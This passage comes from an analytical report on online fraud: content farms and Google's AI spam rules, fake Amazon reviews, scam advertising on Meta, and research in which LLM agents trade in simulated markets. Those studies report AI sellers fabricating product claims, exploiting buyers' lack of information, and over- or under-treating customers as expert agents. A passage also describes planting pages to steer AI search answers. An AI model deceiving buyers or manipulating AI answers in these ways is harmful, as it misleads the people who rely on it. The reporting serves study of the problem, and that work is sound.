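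The 10,000-page farm earns $13.45 a day, or about $480 in 36 days, so on average it covers its $310 cost even if every update catches every farm. If it earned a third as much, it would lose money under those conditions but make a profit if half of all farms escaped each update. Google's continuous checks would shorten the farms' lives, and farms would earn less at first if they were slow to rise in the rankings.

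### What Google asked for in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, Google added to its guidance that it is "critical to manually factcheck and review all AI-generated content" before publishing it. The review should also cover page titles, summaries and image descriptions. Rijo reports that Google rewrote its advice on invented authors around the same time.

Fact-checking would make a farm far more expensive to run. If a checker who earns $16 an hour spends 15 minutes on each page, the page costs about $4 and the 10,000-page farm costs about $40,000. The farm would then need three million views to recover its costs, up from 23,000. Checking every page would work like the legal minimum that Shapiro recommends, but Google cannot tell whether anybody checked a page. Careful publishers may therefore pay to follow the advice while farms ignore it, unless Google's systems can detect the resulting errors.

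### Whether the farms still rank

Some AI-written farms do get caught. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) described Google's August spam update as focused on mass-produced AI pages. A consultant's case studies from GSQi include a site that mixed AI-written text with pages generated from templates, on a subject where bad advice could harm readers' health or finances, and an automatically generated shopping site that earned commissions from Amazon. These examples show what Google penalised, but not how many farms escaped, because the consultant started from sites that had lost traffic. Measuring survival would mean choosing a group of sites when they launch and following all of them.

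Southern (2026), in *Heavily AI-Flagged Pages Still Rank Across Google's Top 10*, reported that pages with higher scores from AI-detection software tended to rank lower, and that higher scores also went with fewer pages in Google's index. But heavily flagged pages still appeared in the top ten. The correlation does not prove that Google penalises AI writing itself, because sites that publish a lot of it may have other weaknesses. A flagged page in the top ten may be a useful page that Google's policy permits, or a human-written page that the detector got wrong.

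"Best of" lists are a clearer test of deception because they present advertisements as independent reviews. A software company might publish an article on the ten best accounting programs and rank its own first. In early 2026, the search consultant Lily Ray examined companies that had benefited from this tactic and found that most of their gains had disappeared within a month, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Google had not announced any change, and Ray used selected examples.

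Kevin Indig, a growth adviser, found a smaller effect in a larger study, described by Rijo (2026) in *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion*. Indig collected 5.32 million search results for 60,000 queries in August 2026. At least one list article appeared in the top ten for 55 percent of queries. To look for a demotion, Indig compared January with August for a fixed set of 2,400 queries. Lists held first place for 19 to 20 percent of them in January and 15 to 16 percent in August. But median traffic to lists published by vendors rose 38 percent.

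These findings can both be true. Google may have removed the worst lists and sent their readers to the remaining ones, and the median can rise even if a minority of pages have very large losses. Individual gains and losses are also hard to interpret because rankings normally change, and only about half of the queries had the same page in first place in both months. Indig had not yet run the final check on the software that decided which pages were lists. The study is much stronger evidence than Ray's examples about how "best of" lists fared as a whole, and it suggests that they survived, but it does not show that any particular deceptive list did.

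### Manipulating AI answers

Google now often puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the ordinary search results. Exploiters can use a bad page to influence what the summary recommends even if readers never open the page, so readers have even less chance to notice that it is bad.

In January 2026, Ray tested this by writing about a Google "Authenticity Update" that had never happened. A puzzled website owner soon found Google's AI describing the update in detail. Ray later studied 100 searches for business software. When an AI answer cited a page on which a company had ranked itself first, the answer left that company out of its recommendations 83 percent of the time. The self-promotion usually failed, but if a page costs a few cents, succeeding about one time in six may be enough. The sample covers a single industry. Rijo also points out that Ray has a commercial interest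 in the subject, because consultancies like Ray's sell help to companies that Google has penalised.

By June 2026, Google's spam policies covered attempts to manipulate AI answers. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cited a Cornell Tech paper on why this manipulation is hard to stop at its source. According to Montti (2026), in *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected*, Google's researchers have found that AI-written spam is becoming harder to catch and that judging a page's text may no longer be enough. Email filters had a similar problem when spammers began to vary their wording.

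### What happened to careful publishers

While a content farm can outrank careful publishers, they lose readers in proportion to the search positions they lose. Epicurious paid for a better recipe and still ranked below eHow on Google. After its Panda update, Google said that many "great publishers" were getting more traffic, but not how much of their earlier loss they had recovered.

Enforcement hurt some careful sites too. Digital Inspiration, an independent technology blog, lost much of its Google traffic on the day Panda launched. eHow, which many people had expected Panda to target, was not hit until 46 days later. Digital Inspiration asked Google to reconsider, then realised the request was unlikely to help because Google had changed its ranking formula and had not singled out the blog. Its traffic began to improve after two weeks, according to its post *Site Traffic Improves Two Weeks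 After Google's Panda Update*. Schwartz also warned of possible collateral damage from the September and December 2026 updates.

Such a mistake hurts a careful publisher more than a content farm owner. Someone with 50 cheap sites can lose one and carry on, but a publisher that has put years of work into a single site may run out of money before its ranking recovers.

Publishers can also lose readers to Google's AI answers. A publisher's average position in search results falls when a farm outranks it, but an AI Overview can reduce its clicks even if its position holds, because people get their answer without visiting the site. A publisher can tell the two apart by comparing its positions and clicks over time and checking whether it lost clicks mainly on searches that show an AI answer. Removing farms would help publishers that were outranked but would do little to recover clicks lost to AI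 answers.

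## Online marketplaces: fake reviews and sellers who cash in a good name

Marketplaces such as eBay and Amazon publish ratings that show shoppers what earlier customers thought, a record that readers of content farms lack. If a buyer leaves one star for a faulty phone charger, later buyers see it, and the seller loses sales even among people it has never dealt with. A good rating system comes fairly close to the perfect word of mouth in Klein and Leffler's model.

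Ratings describe past sales. A seller with an excellent record can start shipping bad goods and keep earning until its ratings fall. A seller can also buy fake positive reviews.

### Cashing in a good name on eBay

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed the feedback histories of eBay sellers. When a seller received its first negative rating, its sales went from growing by 5 percent a week to shrinking by 8 percent a week. If those rates lasted for ten weeks, a seller that started with 100 sales a week would end with 163 a week without the negative rating and 43 with it.

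Later complaints did much less damage than the first and arrived 25 percent faster. One explanation is that a seller who has lost a spotless record has a smaller reputation premium to protect, and so takes less care. Buyers may also be more willing to complain about a seller who already has a complaint, or the seller may have a lasting problem, such as a bad supplier.

Sellers with poor reputations were more likely to leave eBay. Just before leaving, sellers received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. We would expect this if some of them were cashing in on their reputations. But illness or a failing business could also make a seller deliver late and then leave, so the pattern doesn't show how many sellers cheated on purpose or how much they earned by it.

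In an earlier version of the study, Cabral and Hortacsu (2004) noted that a seller who leaves with a bad record may return under a new identity, because pseudonyms are easy to get. They also described how sellers could get a good record without selling anything, by buying items on eBay and collecting favourable feedback as buyers.

### Buying reviews on Amazon

Amazon sellers could buy praise more directly. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) describes private Facebook groups where sellers recruited people to order a product, give it five stars and collect a refund through PayPal. For about 15 percent of the products, sellers also paid reviewers a bonus, typically around $6. In 2020, the researchers found about 23 of these groups on an average day, with about 16,000 members each, although many people probably belonged to several. Facebook kept deleting groups,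 but new ones soon replaced them. Because the reviewers had ordered the product, Amazon marked most of their reviews as verified purchases.

Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants picked posts from the groups and used the sellers' own search instructions to find the products on Amazon. This gave the researchers about 1,500 products whose sellers they had seen asking for fake reviews, whereas earlier studies had to infer fakery from suspicious patterns. The products already had an average rating of 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw them in the groups. The median product had been on sale for five months, and almost none came from a well-known brand.

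Fake reviews are a better deal for sellers of shoddy goods. He and colleagues calculated how many extra sales a review must bring in to pay for itself:

extra sales needed = (cost of the product + taxes and fees) / profit on a genuine sale

Suppose the phone-charger shop sells its chargers on Amazon for $10 and pays an 8 percent commission. Each fake review costs the shop a charger plus, at the rates in the study, about $1.75 in taxes and fees. If the charger is shoddy and costs $7, the shop earns $2.20 on a genuine sale and recovers the cost of the review after four extra sales. A sound charger costs $9 and earns only 20 cents, so the shop needs 54 extra sales. The formula leaves out the risk that Amazon will ban the seller.

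| | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| Recruiting on Facebook | median 6 days, mean 23 days |
| Higher average rating | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Higher sales | more than 4 weeks, but fading once recruiting stopped |
| Better position in Amazon's search results | still there two months after recruiting stopped |
| Time until Amazon deleted a review | median 53 days, mean over 100 days |

Amazon eventually deleted about 43 percent of the reviews on these products. It seems to have chosen well, since most of the deleted reviews gave five stars. But most sellers had finished recruiting reviewers long before the deletions. Their advantage usually ended because they stopped paying for reviews, after which ratings and sales fell without Amazon's intervention.

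Sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. This increase overstates the effect of the reviews, because it includes the reviewers' own refunded orders and because many sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time. He and his colleagues therefore used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual. They compared 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting around that time, and so gained few reviews, with 1,307 whose sellers had recruited at other times.

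The comparison confirmed that fake reviews raise sales. Amazon ranks its bestselling product number one, and products that kept their fake reviews had lower rank numbers than would be expected from what happened to the purged group. He and colleagues put the difference at 45.5 percent, but their estimate of −0.375 on a logarithmic scale works out to 31 percent. A change in rank doesn't translate directly into a number of sales.

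Buyers' later ratings count against the argument, made by some economists, that fake reviews could help buyers if good but unknown sellers use them to get noticed. Products listed for less than four months, with eight reviews or fewer, had a larger rise in sales than established products, but their sales also dropped afterwards. Once sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, the average product's ratings fell below their earlier level. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than a fifth of new reviews two months after it ended had one star. Some of those buyers may have been punishing an inflated rating more than a bad product, but good products that needed a first push should not have received so many one-star reviews.

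Honest rivals lose when this happens, because a product that climbs the search results pushes others down. Amazon did not appear to be demoting products that buy reviews, and He and colleagues suggest that it could also do this. It would need to catch them sooner, and *Detecting Fake Review Buyers Using Network Structure*, by He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), offers a way. A pool of people who review for refunds will review many of the same products, so the products form tight clusters that software can find. A seller can't easily avoid detection without finding reviewers who work for nobody else.

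### Making sellers stake money on their claims

Few researchers can change the rules of a real marketplace, so several have built simulated ones in which language models buy and sell. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called TruthMarketTwin, in which ten sellers and ten buyers trade for ten rounds. Sellers know whether a product is high or low quality, but buyers find out only after paying. Buyers then give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which other buyers see after a delay.

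In one version of the market, sellers can also attach a warrant to a listing, which means staking money on the claim that the product is as good as advertised. A buyer who feels cheated can pay $1 to challenge the claim, and receives the stake if the claim was false. The seller's profit on each unit is

profit = price for the advertised quality − cost of the true quality − stake, if a challenge succeeds

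A product advertised as high quality sells for $8 and carries a stake of $8. A high-quality product costs $4 to make and a low-quality one costs $2.

| What the seller does | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality as high quality | 8 − 4 = $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality as high quality | 8 − 2 = $6 | −$4 |
| Does the same with a warrant, and the buyer challenges | 8 − 2 − 8 = −$2 | $3 |

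If buyers challenge a false warrant with probability p, a seller who cheats under warrant earns 6 − 8p dollars on average. That is less than the $4 an honest seller earns once p exceeds one quarter. More generally, a warrant deters cheating when the stake multiplied by the chance of a challenge exceeds what the seller saves by cheating. The phone-charger shop saves $2 on each shoddy charger, so if only one cheated customer in ten would challenge, the stake would have to exceed $20, twice the price of the charger.

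A warrant is like the deposit that Gatta and colleagues modelled, but it covers a single claim, and the buyer starts enforcement. The platform doesn't have to detect the fraud, although someone still has to decide whether the claim was false.

About 46 sales per run (13 percent) were deceptive with ratings alone, compared with about 14 (3 percent) with warrants. Warrants also raised sellers' profits by 32 percent and buyers' gains by 91 percent, mostly because sellers made more high-quality goods. Lei and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers also found that warrants reduced cheating.

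The simulation is a weaker test of ratings than it appears. Buyers had so much money to spend that every listed product sold, whatever the seller's record, and the marketplace fixed the prices, so a bad rating didn't reduce a seller's income. A seller that cared only about profit would have cheated on every sale and made $54 a round, while an honest one could make $16. The AI sellers made about $12 on average and cheated far less than their incentives suggested. The experiment shows how these models behaved when cheating carried no penalty, but not how much a reputation system would restrain them if buyers avoided badly rated sellers, as they did on eBay.

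The threat of losing money can't fully explain why sellers cheated less in the market with warrants. Cheating sellers there made $84 per run from 14 deceptive sales, exactly $6 each, and none of them seems to have lost a stake. Sellers could also cheat without a warrant, and buyers would still have bought the product. The sellers' instructions in this market described truth warrants and penalties for misleading claims, which may by itself have made the models more honest.

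Lei and colleagues also questioned the sellers in every round, outside the game. One question asked what they would do at the start of the market, when buyers can't see their history. In 43.4 percent of answers, they chose to sell low quality "while buyers are blind" instead of making a good first impression. That figure measures what the models said they would do, not how often they cheated in the early rounds. Another question described a similar gap, the delay before ratings appear, but its exploitative option said the seller would "act dishonestly", and only 16.2 percent chose it. Such a large difference suggests that the wording mattered a great deal. All the sellers said they would sell low quality in a final round, as Klein and Leffler would have predicted.

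All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and each condition had only five runs. A more capable model might detect that this market doesn't penalize unwarranted cheating and do much more of it.

### When nobody can check the claim

A warrant works only if someone can establish whether the claim was true. A buyer can tell that a charger has failed, but not whether a shirt is organic. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what a platform can do when its only evidence is complaints, some of them mistaken.

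In one experiment, language models received partial records of real products and wrote listings in competition with other sellers. An added claim counted as fabricated if the product's full record did not support it. Even when the models were instructed to be honest, fabrication rates under competitive pressure were between 63 and 80 percent. These rates may be slightly too high, since even a full record can omit something true. AI buyers offered little protection. Four models choosing between an honest listing and one padded with invented features picked the padded one at least 80 percent of the time.

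Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that lowers a seller's reputation as complaints rise. With the values they used, it is

loss of reputation = c × (1 + 3.6r) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)

where r is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. Sellers whose complaint rate is below 7.5 percent lose nothing, because even honest sellers get some mistaken complaints. For the same complaint rate, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with the worst. The reason is that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each complaint about one of them probably stands for more deception. This addresses the problem on eBay, where a good name is worth most to a seller who is about to abuse it.

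The threshold protected honest sellers, who kept all of their sales, compared with 91 percent under a simpler penalty proportional to all complaints. Buyers benefited because sellers with falling ratings attracted fewer customers. But the penalty alone barely changed what the AI sellers wrote. They cut back on fabrication only when the researchers also showed them a short note after each fall in reputation, prompting them to reconsider what might have caused it. When the note stayed in memory, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that had fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

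The note is hard to rely on in a real market because the seller's owner decides whether the AI agent reads what the platform sends. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may work out that false claims reduce their sales, or they may work out how to stay just below the threshold. A seller that did this perfectly could keep misleading about 2 percent of buyers without any penalty. When Yang and colleagues told models to try this, the models misjudged the threshold and lost their reputations.

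### When reputation encourages a different kind of cheating

Buyers can punish sellers only for cheating they notice. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates a market for expert services such as car repair, where customers often can't tell whether they needed the work they paid for. Each customer has either a big problem or a small one, and only the expert knows which. The expensive treatment costs the expert $6 and solves either problem, while the cheap one costs $2 and solves only the small problem. Under-treatment means giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, and over-treatment means giving the expensive one for a small problem.

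Four experts and four customers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds. In the version with reputation, customers could recognise experts they had used before, but they saw no ratings from others. The effect depended on what the researchers had told the experts to care about:

| Experts' instructions | Effect of reputation on under-treatment | Effect of reputation on over-treatment |
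|---|---|---|
| Maximise own earnings | no clear change, near 100% | hardly ever happened |
| No stated goal | about 6 points lower | hardly ever happened |
| Care only about fairness | no clear change, near zero | about 22 points higher |
| Maximise joint earnings with the customer | about 7 points lower | about 11 points higher |

Over-treatment rose only among experts instructed to consider the customer, probably because an under-treated customer still has the problem and remembers who failed to fix it, while an over-treated customer leaves satisfied. An expert who wants to keep a good name therefore chooses the expensive treatment to be safe. This is less harmful than leaving the problem unsolved, but it wastes money, and customer complaints will not reveal it.

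Reputation did not reliably make customers better off either. When experts had no stated goal, the four customers together earned $184 over the 16 rounds with reputation and $103 without it. When experts tried to maximise their own earnings, customers earned $55 with reputation and $160 without it. They could have earned $102 by staying out of the market. Customers mostly looked at prices and kept returning to cheap experts who had cheated them.

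### From simulated markets to real ones

Erlei and Meub compared their results with an experiment in which people played almost the same game. Under-treatment by human experts fell from 73 to 64 percent when customers could recognise them. AI experts instructed to maximise their own earnings under-treated practically every customer with a big problem, whether or not customers could recognise them, while those instructed to be fair almost never did. The instructions therefore mattered far more than the market's rules. In a real market, the agent's owner writes the instructions, and owners who earn more by cheating have a reason to write selfish ones. A simulation in which researchers choose the instructions can show how each kind of agent behaves, but not which kind will dominate.

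The simulations also run in rounds rather than days. They can show that sellers cheat while ratings lag behind, but they have no equivalent of the 53 days Amazon took to delete the median fake review. Estimating how long the window lasts in practice requires data from real platforms.

More seriously, the simulated rating systems contain no market for false ratings, which Amazon sellers used to get round the real one. Xiong and colleagues found that a top rating for an AI agent can cost less than six cents, so false ratings would probably be a worse problem in a market of AI traders. A penalty based on complaints could also tempt sellers to pay for false complaints about their rivals. This is rarely worthwhile on Amazon, according to He and colleagues, because a seller must pay the full price of the rival's product and then shares the benefit with every other competitor. A platform for AI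 agents could keep that protection by accepting complaints only from agents that have paid for what they are complaining about. If anyone with a new account can complain for free, a dishonest seller could use the penalty to drive out honest ones.

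## Scam advertising on Meta's platforms

Shoppers on Amazon can rate a seller, and bad ratings eventually reduce that seller's sales. People scammed through a Facebook advertisement usually deal with the scammer elsewhere, and Facebook still earns the advertising fee. A platform in this position can become fraud-tolerant, meaning it knowingly leaves some fraud in place because removing it would reduce revenue or growth.

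The best-documented case is Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025, Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* described internal documents that Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff had written since 2021. Reuters reported on more of the documents in December, and the Pulitzer Prizes have since republished the series.

### What Meta estimated

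In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1 percent of its revenue for the year, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. This category also included illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products, so not every ad in it cheated the people who clicked. A narrower category, "higher risk" scam ads, covered those that showed clear signs of fraud. Meta's staff estimated that users saw 15 billion of these ads a day and that the ads brought in about $7 billion a year, roughly 4 percent of revenue.

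Those two figures imply that scammers paid about $1,300 for a million views, compared with just under $80 for a million of Storm's spam emails. The higher price may be worth paying because Meta chooses who sees each ad. According to the documents, users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1 percent projection "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it counted many legitimate ads and that Meta later arrived at a lower number, which he would not give. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* reports a similar statement from Meta that fraud accounts for less than 10 percent of revenue. The projection is therefore best read as an upper estimate with an unknown error. But Meta's executives used it as the starting point for their targets, which were to reduce the share to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, 6 percent by the end of 2026 and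 5.8 percent in 2027, still more than half of the original share.

### Who could keep advertising

Meta's automated systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and Meta bans only those rated at 95 percent or more. If the systems rate ten advertisers at 90 percent and the ratings are accurate, nine of them are fraudsters, and all ten can keep advertising.

Any threshold for banning advertisers involves a tradeoff between missed frauds and wrongful bans. Among advertisers who are exactly 95 percent likely to be fraudsters, there are 19 fraudsters for every honest advertiser, so a 95 percent threshold makes sense only if one wrongful ban is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in place. That may be roughly true for Meta's own income, since Meta loses revenue from every advertiser it bans, while the victims bear the cost of the frauds it misses.

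A small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders could collect more than 500. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of them. The staff hoped to reduce this to 75 percent.

### How penalty bids work

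Meta sells advertising space by auction. In 2024, it began to charge suspected fraudsters more to win, a policy that it calls "penalty bids". The policy works in four steps:

1. Before the auction, Meta's systems estimate the probability that each advertiser is a fraudster.
2. Meta removes advertisers that reach the 95 percent threshold.
3. Suspects below the threshold can still bid, but they have to beat the other bids by a margin.
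4. A suspect that wins pays the higher price, and one that falls short loses the slot to somebody else.

Suppose a suspected scammer bids $15 per thousand views in each of three auctions. The best honest bids are $8, $9 and $12, and the second-best honest bids are $7, $8 and $9. Under a common auction rule, the winner pays the lowest price that would still have won. Without a penalty, the scammer wins all three auctions and pays $8, $9 and $12.

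Now suppose the scammer must bid at least 1.5 times the best honest bid. In the first auction it needs 1.5 × $8 = $12, so it still wins, but pays $12 instead of $8. In the second it wins and pays $13.50. In the third it would need $18, more than it is willing to pay, so the honest bidder wins. That bidder pays $10, because the scammer's bid now counts as only $15 / 1.5 = $10.

| Policy | Scam ads shown | Price in each auction | Meta's income |
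|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3 | $8, $9, $12 | $29.00 |
| Scammer must bid 1.5 times as much | 2 | $12, $13.50, $10 | $35.50 |
| Scammer must bid twice as much | 0 | $7.50, $8, $9 | $24.50 |
| Ban | 0 | $7, $8, $9 | $24.00 |

The moderate penalty removes one scam ad in three and raises Meta's income by 22 percent. The heavier penalty removes all of them and lowers income by about 16 percent. A platform could therefore choose a penalty that reduces fraud somewhat and increases its income, but it would lose income by going further. Stone said that Meta aimed to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests after the launch found fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. If those findings are right, Meta set the penalty above the most profitable level.

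The example also implies that penalties tend to drive out the least lucrative scams first and leave the ones that take more money from victims, because those scammers can afford higher bids.

Honest advertisers do best under a ban because they win all three slots and pay less for them, with no scammer pushing up the price. Meta loses only $5, even though the scammer had been paying $29, because honest advertisers fill the empty slots. Similarly, Meta would lose less than $7 billion a year by removing all the higher-risk scam ads. How much less depends on how many other advertisers want the space.

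### The limit on enforcement, and the expected fines

According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year. Meta's revenue in that period was $90 billion, so the limit was

0.0015 × $90 billion = $135 million

The higher-risk scam ads brought in about $3.5 billion every six months. If the limit applied to all the revenue from blocked ads, the team could have removed less than 4 percent of these scam ads. It could have removed several times as many if Meta subtracted what other advertisers paid for the same space. But honest ads blocked by mistake also counted toward the limit. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone said the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

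Meta's staff also compared the income with the likely penalties. They expected fines of up to $1 billion, which the higher-risk ads would earn back in about 52 days. A November 2024 document said that six months of income from these ads almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". According to the same document, Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

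### China: a crackdown and its reversal

China's government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta's revenue from these advertisers grew from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024, more than a tenth of its total revenue that year. Meta calculated that about 19 percent of the 2024 amount, more than $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

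Meta set up a team to reduce the share, which fell from 19 to 9 percent in the second half of 2024. After what a document described as an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg), Meta asked the team to pause its work and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 percent, reversing most of the improvement. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. At 2024 sales, the ten-point reduction was worth about $1.8 billion a year.

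Meta sells most of its Chinese advertising through 11 large agencies, which share their accounts with smaller ones. When Meta's systems flag an ad from a large agency's account, the ad keeps running until a person reviews it. That can take days, which a staff member noted was long enough for scammers "to accomplish their objectives".

Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, tested the system in November 2025 with ads that promised a return of 10 percent a week. Horwitz told three smaller agencies that the ads would break Meta's rules, and all three agreed to help for a signup fee of $30 or less. The ads reached more than 20,000 people and drew over three dozen inquiries. Meta's AI tool offered ten new versions, one of which began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

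At these prices, a scammer can return for almost nothing. One who earns $100 a day more than an honest advertiser would recover a $30 fee in about seven hours. In May 2025, Meta's staff considered closing some of the worst Chinese accounts, but they expected the advertisers to move to other accounts and wrote that "it's likely the revenue will return."

### Checking who the advertisers are

Universal advertiser verification would make re-entry harder, since everyone would have to pass an identity check before buying an ad. Google announced in 2020 that it would phase in verification, and by 2025 it said it had verified more than 90 percent of its advertisers. Meta's staff believed they could introduce it in any country within six weeks. They estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could also reduce Meta's revenue by up to 4.8 percent, which would have been $7.9 billion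 in 2024. Meta decided to accept universal verification only where lawmakers required it. Stone said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70 percent of Meta's revenue now comes from advertisers it considers verified.

A 2023 Taiwanese law on financial ads did not reduce scams enough, so regulators ordered large platforms to verify every advertiser and told Meta it would be fined $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, so it would be cheaper to leave than to disobey. Ads that broke Meta's rules were worth about $342 million a year there, the equivalent of 1,900 fines. Meta verified its advertisers before the deadline. Taiwan fined it only about $590,000 in 2025, so the threat of larger fines seems to have changed Meta's behaviour more than the fines it paid.

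Taiwan's government reported that investment scam ads fell by 96 percent and impersonation scams by 94 percent. Verification doesn't explain the whole decline, because Taiwan also built a system to scan Meta's ads and a portal where citizens could report them. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29 percent in the places that required it. But Meta's systems then showed the blocked ads more often to users in other countries, which recovered much of the lost revenue. Staff noted that the harm moved to those countries too.

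By the end of 2025, only a few markets, including Taiwan and Singapore, had made universal verification compulsory. Meta's "playbook" for delaying such requirements was to offer a voluntary scheme first and later ask for more time. In Hong Kong, its staff helped regulators draft a voluntary charter, and a lobbyist reported that the final wording contained no new commitments. Meta's staff also estimated that it could have to pay up to $9.3 billion if Europe and Britain made it liable for part of users' scam losses, which would give it a financial reason to remove scams.

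### Why users and honest advertisers stayed

Meta's user numbers and advertising revenue kept growing after the Reuters reports. According to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), 3.64 billion people used Meta's apps on an average day in September 2026, 3 percent more than a year earlier. Advertising revenue in the third quarter rose 26 percent to $63 billion. Some people may have left because of scams, but too few to offset the growth.

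Users had limited reason to leave. Fifteen billion scam ads a day is about four per user, which most people can scroll past, and the losses fall on the few who respond. Victims may also blame the scammer rather than Facebook. Anyone who leaves loses touch with friends who stay, which gives users a reason to stay even when they know about the fraud.

An honest advertiser who leaves Meta loses customers to competitors and does almost nothing to reduce scams. Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity operations, warned that lost trust makes advertising less effective for everyone who buys it (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). Each advertiser bears only a small part of that loss. Meta did pay attention when the harmed customers were powerful. In 2022, it told staff to concentrate on scammers posing as celebrities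 and major brands, because these scams could upset public figures and advertisers.

It is unclear whether stricter rivals gained or lost business as a result. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business, found that TikTok was stricter and that Google required thorough identity checks. An internal Meta review concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Google remained the world's largest seller of advertising with these checks in place, but there is no good evidence that they won it customers from Meta. Meta's rapid growth in China doesn't prove that lax checks were profitable either, because Shein and Temu, shopping companies that Meta did not regard as part of its fraud problem, together spent about $17 million a day, equivalent to a third of Meta's Chinese revenue in 2024.

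Comparing fraud across platforms is also difficult. Platformer noted that Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, while Meta had removed 134 million in 2025 by early November. A higher number could mean better enforcement or more fraud, and no platform publishes the share of its ads that are scams.

Small advertisers competing with scammers for ad space were probably the careful businesses that lost most clearly. Santa Clara County in California argues this in a lawsuit against Meta, described in BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026), but has not yet proved it in court. The argument fits the auction example, in which scammers outbid honest firms or raise the price those firms pay.

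### Meta's reported progress and the 2026 lawsuits

In November 2025, Meta said users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. A spokesperson quoted in *Meta Is Sued Over Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram* said Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them. These figures may reflect a real improvement, but people may also report fewer scams because Meta ignored their earlier reports, or because AI has made the ads harder to recognise.

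Public searches of Meta's ad library are not a reliable check for scams. In Japan, Meta's staff identified the words people used to find scams in the library. They ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up, until they had found none for four days. Stone pointed out that this removed the ads from the platforms as well as from the library. But the searches no longer gave regulators a fair sample, because Meta had cleaned up the ads they were likely to inspect. Meta later used the same method in other countries. An outside audit of randomly chosen ads would be more informative.

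The US Virgin Islands filed the first lawsuit by an attorney general over the scams in December 2025. The lawsuit repeatedly cited the November article, according to Reuters' *Meta is sued by US Virgin Islands over ads for scams* (2025). The Consumer Federation of America sued in April 2026 and Santa Clara County in May. On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*).

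Rhode Island alleges that Meta's AI tools sometimes helped scammers, and that Meta charged suspected scammers more instead of blocking them. The state also alleges, in a complaint quoted by Stanciuc, that banned advertisers can return as soon as they supply a different email address or phone number. One ad in the complaint promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and appeared in more than 2,000 versions. The state wants refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the ads, a court-appointed monitor and a civil penalty for each violation. Meta's documents recorded a surge in fraud in 2022, more than four years before the first state sued.

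### How late and how large a penalty can be

In August 2026, Meta agreed to settle claims by 47 states and several territories that it had designed Instagram to addict minors and had misled the public about the risks. Although that settlement concerned a different kind of harm, it gives some idea of what Meta might eventually pay for scam advertising.

Reported totals for Meta's settlement with US states range from $16.7 billion in AFP's *Meta, US states agree $16.7 bn settlement in landmark teen safety case* (2026) to "up to $18 billion" in Holt's *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit* (2026). The best source is the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, a party to the settlement. Its *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) puts the amount between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, depending on whether companies such as TikTok,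 Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms. News From The States reported that the conditional part is $5.3 billion, or 30 percent, which implies a total of $17.7 billion and may explain the rounded figure of $18 billion. Some totals may also include money for separate claims about user data, which the settlement resolves too.

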